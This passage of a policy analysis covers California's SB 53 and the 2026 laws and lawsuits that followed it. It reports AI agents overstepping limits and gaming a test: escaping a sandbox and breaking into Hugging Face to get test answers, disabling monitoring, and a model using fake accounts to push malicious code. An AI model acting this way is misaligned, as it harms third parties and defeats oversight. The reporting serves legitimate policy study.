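Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but said it would be "woefully inadequate" if Congress copied it for the whole country. The group said the law lacked a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, a way for an agency to update the law, and a power to respond to emergencies. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

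The criticism about verification is the most serious. Without an auditor, the state will learn of violations mainly from journalists, employees and its own suspicions, and is likely to catch only the obvious ones. The criticism about updating applies much more to Congress than to California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53. Even the first version of SB 1047 went further than SB 53 on emergencies, because its proposed agency would have advised on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency.

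Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe how the company applies safeguards in response to its assessments, and the company must then do what it described. The company therefore decides how strong its duty is, but the group overstated its case when it wrote that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a released model has no duty to reduce it "in any way".

Wiener defended the law by saying it makes companies' voluntary safety commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University described transparency from frontier developers as one of the AI policy ideas with the most consensus. The Assembly committee's staff repeated the expert group's argument that disclosure gives legislators the evidence they need to write good rules. Staff also noted that companies' existing reports vary so much in detail that some models can look safer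 than others merely because of how their developers describe them.

This is a good argument for collecting the information, but it works only if the disclosures are detailed and comparable enough to learn from. The act's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law makes reporting mandatory without ensuring that it is standardized or objective. If five companies run biology experiments with different volunteers, tools and pass marks, and each publishes a one-sentence summary, nobody can use the results to work out how large a future experiment should be. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

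The law also doesn't assign anyone to compare the frameworks and transparency reports and propose a standard for sufficient testing. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, but only about the definitions of frontier models and their developers. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

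## 2026: what companies published and how the law was enforced

By the time SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the leading developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks. The law made a company's promises enforceable only if they were in the document the company used as its SB 53 framework. Even then, the wording of each promise determined how much it required of the company.

OpenAI began 2026 with its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known threat. The framework sets no number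 for "meaningful", so OpenAI could have argued that the result of the earlier biology experiment, 5 successes out of 20 against 2 out of 20, did or did not reach High.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers a longer list of dangers, including harmful manipulation, and uses "critical capability levels." If a model has reached one of these levels, Google reviews the case for its safety before an external launch. The 2025 revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

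In December 2025, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This lets Anthropic set itself goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But the attorney general can't fine Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, unless the company has also misled the public about it. Anthropic can also weaken that policy without giving the justification that SB 53 requires for material changes to a framework.

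OpenAI's framework leaves the company some discretion. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators when a release warrants deeper testing, but only where it decides such testing is available and feasible. It also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Doing so would not violate the framework, because the framework allows it.

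In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to accept the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the company's testing agreement with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as part of any route to compliance. The enacted law includes only a narrow version of this idea. The state can designate federal rules that developers may follow to satisfy the incident-reporting duty.

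The companies' promises about when to stop development mostly became looser in 2026. In its twice-yearly index of nine companies, the Future of Life Institute found that four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. According to KQED, they did this while publicly suggesting that they were open to a pause. OpenAI's testing practices became stricter after July, for reasons that had little to do with SB 53.

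### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law within six weeks, in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI blamed an ambiguous sentence in its framework, and a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincerity about what it had meant would not settle whether it had complied. A court would have to decide what the sentence required, and whether a company's private understanding of its own framework matters when the public can read only the published text.

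Fortune, which published Nolan's article, thought the case could set a precedent. By early December 2026, no fine or ruling on the complaint had become public, so companies still don't know how a court would read an unclear framework.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, KQED reported. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its servers using stolen credentials and another previously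 unknown flaw.

About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use tools and act with little human direction. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and believed they wanted the test answers. METR thought the main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On either account, the agents were trying to beat the test by a method other than the one OpenAI wanted to measure.

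Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI has said it learned that its own models were involved only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Switching off the filters was a standard way to find out what the model could do, and was good practice in itself. But a model without its filters is more dangerous than the one customers will get, and it exists inside the company before any release. Legislators had spent two years arguing about what tests had to establish, and had given much less attention to whether the tests were safe to run.

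### Which duties in SB 53 applied before release

At least one of the models was unreleased, so OpenAI did not yet have to publish a transparency report on it. But OpenAI had to follow its published framework even before a release, and the framework had to cover internal use. If OpenAI promised in the framework to isolate or monitor its hacking tests and then did not, it broke the law even though nobody was hurt.

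Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders for evaluation is not a release, but the rules on internal use contain no similar exception for tests. OpenAI would therefore seem to have a weak case if it argued that testing a model isn't using it. It has a better argument about scale, because the framework has to deal only with catastrophic risks, and the intruders at Hugging Face reached five datasets. The state would reply that agents able to do this unnoticed could have attacked something more important than a website for sharing models.

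The law's ban on misleading statements also applied. The California Attorney General alleges in the state's complaint that OpenAI assured the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Under SB 53, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for each assurance that concerned how it managed catastrophic risk and was both false and unreasonable.

OpenAI would also have had to send the Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had made one.

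The duty to report incidents was the weakest, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The California Assembly committee's list of late amendments shows that Wiener narrowed some categories of incident in September 2025 to those that actually result in harm. Without the injury requirement, the break-in would clearly have counted as a reportable incident.

The deception provision, which requires no injury, better fits a later discovery. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The law's exception for tests designed to produce deception would not cover ordinary internal work. If agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk,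 the company had 15 days to tell the state.

Outsiders can't check whether it did. Incident reports are exempt from public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027, so the law's first year has produced no official count of incidents. KQED noted that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no equivalent rule for developers whose models escape. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. The law gives the public no way to tell whether their competitors had no failures or didn't disclose them.

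Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong and that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". This is the closest Wiener has come to confirming that the need for Newsom's signature shaped the bill, though he did not say which provisions he gave up to get it.

### What the enrolled SB 1047 would have required

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, and if OpenAI's models were large and expensive enough to be covered, OpenAI would have had to assess each model before using it. But the enrolled bill made an exception, both to this duty and to the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, for use that was exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's lawyers would have relied on that exception in July 2026.

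OpenAI might have lost, because the exception covered only *reasonable* evaluation. The attorney general could have argued that it is unreasonable to run a hacking test with the filters off in a sandbox that has a path to the internet. OpenAI would have answered that it did not know about the flaw. A court would then have asked how hard OpenAI had looked for it, and why nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

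Other duties in SB 1047 had no exception for tests, including the duties to have a protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down. But a shutdown switch would have been of little use during the attack, because OpenAI did not know it was happening. The bill's security rules were also limited, because they were mainly about keeping thieves and hackers away from the model, and in July a model got out. SB 53 is better worded on this point because it specifically mentions models that get around oversight.

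SB 1047 would have done more to inform the state. Its definition of a safety incident was broader, and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as well as failures of a developer's controls. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but a cautious company would probably have reported it anyway. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so the government had some knowledge of the break-in.

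SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. The break-in arguably harmed property, which would have been enough for the state to seek a fine. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the fine for a first violation could have reached $50 million, 50 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The state would still have had to prove that OpenAI violated SB 1047 and that the violation led to the harm.

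Even so, SB 1047 would have been unlikely to prevent the attack. Annual audits would have started in 2026, and an auditor might have asked about the package service, but could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers didn't know about.

### How the state investigated

The state learned about the break-in from public announcements. On 4 August, attorneys general from several other states wrote to OpenAI about it (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026).

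Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, but that is hard to judge without the details, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide.

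This is a practical drawback of leaving record-keeping out of SB 53, since a subpoena can only obtain records that exist. SB 1047's duty to keep test records might not have applied to this experiment, because of the exception for evaluation.

Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. These hires may help the state ask better questions, since his department's staffing estimate for SB 53 had included no such expert.

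### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of his complaint cites two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. The caption and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53.

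SB 53 could still matter to the case, because the state can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of another law. Several of Bonta's allegations would fit such a claim, particularly that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own policies. But the only policies SB 53 requires a company to follow are those in its published framework. If the policies in question were internal manuals, ignoring them may have been careless or deceptive without violating SB 53.

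The remedies available under older laws help explain why Bonta would use them. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the OpenAI Foundation and one by OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it works would probably matter more than the money.

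Bonta mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that for weeks beforehand, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also describes an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. If he can prove there were earlier signs, OpenAI will have trouble presenting the break-in as a surprise.

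OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a process for identifying and disclosing further misbehavior by its models. According to Xinhua, the new safeguards include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and additional monitoring.

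These steps count in OpenAI's favor, and few companies would have published as much. They are weaker as an answer to the suit, which is mainly about what OpenAI did and said before the attack. OpenAI also can't defend itself well by showing that other labs have the same problem, since a whole industry can be careless, as a court found in the 1932 tugboat case. Evidence of a shared problem could even help Bonta, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. Unless OpenAI writes the new safeguards into its published framework, SB 53 does not stop it from dropping them.

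Bonta's case has weak points too. His allegations are unproven, and he makes them on "information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff has grounds to believe but may not know firsthand. Public nuisance usually concerns things like pollution that interfere with a right the whole community shares. An attack on one company's servers fits less obviously, which is presumably why Bonta stresses that the next attack could put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

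If the case goes to trial, much of the argument will be about whether OpenAI took sensible precautions against a danger it knew about. Wiener included a similar test, reasonable care, in SB 1047 but left it out of SB 53. The court will have to decide the question without the protocol, audit reports and list of factors that SB 1047 would have provided.

### A private suit against five companies

A few days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, prepared a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) claims that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know it. It cites incidents at more than one company, including an agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and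 one that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The groups also quote Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry may be able to underwrite. This weakens Anthropic's 2024 case for relying on liability, because a developer probably can't pay for damage that nobody can insure.

Private groups cannot sue for fines under SB 53, so the Unfair Competition Law is one of the few laws they can use instead. Under that law, a private plaintiff, unlike the attorney general, must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. That may be difficult for an advocacy group whose own computers were not attacked.

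## New York, Illinois and California: which dropped duties returned

SB 53 left out three duties that California's legislature had approved in SB 1047: a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and a yearly independent audit. Illinois later enacted the audit, so SB 53 did not mark the limit of what a governor would sign. The other two duties are missing from the later state laws.

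### New York's ban on risky releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about a month before Wiener first added testing provisions to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. A large developer could not release a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer also had to adopt appropriate safeguards, describe its testing procedure in detail in a published protocol, and keep records of specific tests and results so that others could repeat the procedure.

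New York's attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been hurt. The state's legislators went further than California's, who had agreed in August 2024 to allow fines only after harm or an imminent threat.

The ban was weaker in cases of misuse. If a person used a model to hurt others, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented that conduct. For example, the model in the earlier biology experiment may have helped volunteers plan an attack. The attorney general could have argued that publishing its weights was an unreasonable risk. The developer would have answered that hardly any of its users want to start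 an epidemic, so an attack was possible but not probable. This causation test fits harm that has already happened, so a court would have had to work out how to apply it to a risk.

New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before it passed. The State Senate's first print, from March 2025, required an independent compliance audit every year, starting when the act took effect, but the June version had no audit clause. When California committee staff added an audit to SB 53 that July, they cited the RAISE Act as requiring one, apparently relying on an old draft.

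### What Governor Hochul removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that she signed "on the basis of this agreement". *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that she had proposed scaling the bill back following lobbying by the technology industry. New York governors often make agreed changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that alters a law soon after it is signed. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

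The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with a new one, much of it copied from SB 53. The new article has no release ban, no general duty to adopt appropriate safeguards and no duty to keep repeatable test records. The maximum fine fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the section on violations no longer mentions court orders. As in California, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and summarize its assessments of each new model.

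Hochul's stated reason was uniformity. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, quotes a statement in which she said the law built on California's and created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Uniformity is a reason to match whatever California enacted, not an objection to the release ban itself. It would have favored keeping a ban if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

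Uniformity also doesn't explain which differences survived. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that legislators preserved several important provisions of their bill. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amended law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers must pay for, to receive the reports. Hochul therefore accepted differences in deadlines and administration but rejected one that could have kept a model off the market. Industry lobbying explains that pattern better than uniformity, though that doesn't prove what persuaded her.

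One remaining difference that matters for testing is that California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and assessments, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company that promises only "appropriate testing" might satisfy California's wording but would have trouble satisfying New York's. New York's wording gives developers less reason to make vague promises, without requiring the state to decide what a good test is. The report on each model needs only summaries, though, so a developer could still leave out details such as the size of a study.

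New York kept a limited condition on operating frontier models. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the new office, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315 copies most of SB 53 and adds an annual audit. The legislature passed it in May 2026 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

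The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, as well as the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must therefore determine whether the framework covers the ten required subjects, whether the company followed it, and whether the company published what it had to, but does not certify that any model is safe.

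In the biology example, the developer followed its own badly chosen threshold, so the auditor would find that it complied. An auditor who knew some statistics would see that the study was far too small, but the act does not require the report to cover test quality. If the developer had promised 400 volunteers and recruited only 40, the auditor would have to report a material deviation, explain it and recommend how to improve compliance.

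The ban on misleading statements could require a little more of the auditor. If the company told the public that its study proved the model harmless, the auditor would have to consider whether this was materially misleading, and so would have to form a view of what the study showed. This requirement is narrow because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but it is probably the closest that any of the three states' laws comes to making an outsider judge a developer's tests.

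Illinois's audit clause resembles the one that Wiener removed from SB 53 in September 2025, but starts two years earlier. In both, the auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied". SB 53's auditor would also have had to identify any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check. Illinois's clause doesn't require this, so a vague framework may be easier to comply with.

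The independence rules are fairly strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test the model.

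Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, whereas the final version of SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand the full report.

A company that doesn't get an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general a written record of broken promises. California had no such audit requirement when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had to decide whether the company had followed its own ambiguous sentence.

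Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the act takes effect in January 2027 but that some duties start a year later. These include the duty to have a framework, so it begins on the same day as the audit requirement. The delay probably won't matter much, because the same companies will have been following California frameworks for two years by then.

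OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The legislature voted before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot explain the lopsided vote. A compliance audit costs little for a company that already keeps good records and follows its own rules, and it puts pressure on competitors that don't. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

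Illinois showed that a state could go further on audits than SB 53 did. Ten months after California's legislators dropped their audit clause to reduce opposition, Governor Pritzker signed a very similar one, with the support of two of the companies it would bind. Illinois is much weaker evidence about the release ban, because Pritzker did not have to decide whether to sign one in SB 315.

### California's two laws on auditors

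On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to get an audit. The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing methods for doing so. SB 1047 would have had the same agency write binding rules for auditors.

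Unlike the Illinois auditor, a verification organization could tell the developer in the biology example that the study was too small. But the developer would have to choose to hire it, since the law expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

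The law gives developers one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could use the audit to show that it had taken care, much as SB 1047 would have let a developer rely on the quality of its safety protocol.

The first version of McNerney's bill offered developers a far bigger reward. It gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body designated by the attorney general had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (April 2025). Many developers would have wanted that certificate, but a lenient certifier could have deprived victims of compensation.

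By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the immunity, and it went further on standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) analyzed a version in which a new state commission would write "advanced safety standards". The criteria in those standards would have included whether a system had kept its risk at a level appropriate to its uses and to the severity of the potential harm. That would have required the state to say something about how much risk is acceptable, which no version of SB 53 did. The final law does not create a commission. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and working groups help the agency identify standards.

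The other law, AB 1405, governs who may carry out audits. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audit clause to SB 53. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to compromise their independence. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bans this only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could accept a job soon after signing a favorable report.

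The table follows four of SB 1047's duties through these laws.

| Duty | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Appropriate safeguards | Yes | Those promised in the framework | Those promised in the framework | No new duty |
| Test records that others could repeat | Yes | No | No | No |
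| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, of compliance, from 2028 | Voluntary |

MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California bills, while BSA, a software trade association, said the state was moving too quickly because AI standards were still developing. That is a better argument against compulsory audits than against these laws, which are meant to build the standards and the auditing profession first. BSA's worry about fragmentation is more serious, because Illinois already has its own definition of a qualified auditor and California will soon have another.

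Anthropic by then wanted much more than either law provides. The committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of the largest models by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote that the release of models that failed to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". His proposal is stricter than SB 1047, which let developers do their own testing. In 2024, Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop most enforcement that would come before any harm. But Amodei also said then that detailed rules might make sense within two or three years, so his position has changed less than it appears.

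### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. There is little reason to think the order led New York to drop its release ban, since Ha and Andrews both attribute the cuts to industry pressure. The order didn't stop Illinois from adding an audit requirement.

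Congress poses a bigger threat to the audit, because a federal statute could preempt (override) state laws directly. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have done this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

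The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require transparency and third-party audits, and would preempt state laws that impose new substantive obligations on those subjects or on incident reporting. In September, MLex reported that the bill had not advanced. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, described a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing that month. The draft, which went further than the FRONTIER Act, would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

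These proposals would take power from the states, but they also contain duties that SB 53 lacks. The Senate draft includes a version of the power to stop a release, which both Newsom and Hochul kept out of their states' laws. A company that dislikes several sets of state rules might accept stricter duties in return for a single national law.

A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules include independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the act's own. This prevents companies from using a weak federal standard to avoid an audit, though it would not protect the audit requirement if Congress expressly preempted it.

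None of these federal proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) noted that members of the incoming Congress wanted strict AI regulation but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who preferred light regulation. Londono hoped the result would be a modest compromise, but it could also be no law at all, in which case Illinois's audit requirement will begin in January 2028 as planned.

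## What tests could establish about a model's safety, 2024 to 2026

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that no developer could meet its standards. The bill never took effect because Newsom vetoed it, but developers and outside evaluators have since published enough about their tests to judge the claim fairly well. Whether a developer could have complied depends on the version of the bill, the harm being tested for and the model's capability. Capability matters most, because evidence that was good enough for a 2024 model often isn't good enough for a 2026 model.

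### Abilities that testers don't find

Legislators knew in 2024 that a test that finds no hazardous capability is weak evidence of safety. METR's policy director had told them only that tests could provide "early evidence" that a capability was absent. But the problem was largely hypothetical, because tests had found no hazardous capabilities in the models available at the time.

By 2026, evaluators were also running short of hard tests. Before Anthropic deployed its model Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them about AI research. METR wanted to set a quick upper bound by finding a level of difficulty clearly beyond the model, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. To set a bound by testing alone, METR would have needed to write more hard tasks, which takes a lot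 of work because someone has to check that a skilled person can solve them.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it pursued poorly chosen measures of success. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. This is a sensible way to reach a judgment, but it falls far short of what SB 1047 originally required, which was specific tests and results *sufficient* to exclude a capability. METR said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer to make a more confident assessment.

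In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A developer can also look for other evidence, such as by asking its staff what the model can do. Anthropic did this for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6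 had automated any important field.

Evidence from months of public use would have been little help under SB 1047, because it would have come too late. The enrolled bill required an assessment before release, and even the spring 2024 text allowed only 30 days afterward.

### Abilities that appear after release

In 2024, the best-known evidence about later changes to models showed that people could cheaply strip an open model's safeguards, as Brookings had pointed out. A developer can account for that change fairly simply by testing the model with its safeguards off. This is now standard practice in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

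A user who adds something to the model is harder to plan for. Test results can depend heavily on what testers connect a model to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

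A sealed test could not have revealed this behavior, because the model would have had no outside developer to deceive. Measuring how much internet access added to the model's ability would require a matched set of runs without it, in addition to these 43. The rate is also uncertain. Nine out of 43 is 21%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. This is safer, but it makes the tests less like the conditions a criminal would set up, so a developer that tests models without internet access has to extrapolate further from the results.

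This problem is more serious when a company publishes its model's weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can test again before it offers customers a new tool, and withdraw the tool if the results are bad. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the company has to guess before release what other people will do with them. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can bring out a model's abilities the way people on the internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds lower than their own results suggest.

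In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 included a "margin for safety", but nobody knew how large it should be. The bill could have made testing more definite by counting only modifications that people could make with methods known at the time of release. A developer could then have tested the model after removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it on relevant data up to some budget, and adding the best public tools. These tests would have missed unexpected new methods, but a company could have finished them. The June 2024 amendments limited how much computing power someone could put into a modification before the original developer stopped being responsible, but not how far into the future the developer had to anticipate modifications.

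### Models that recognize a test

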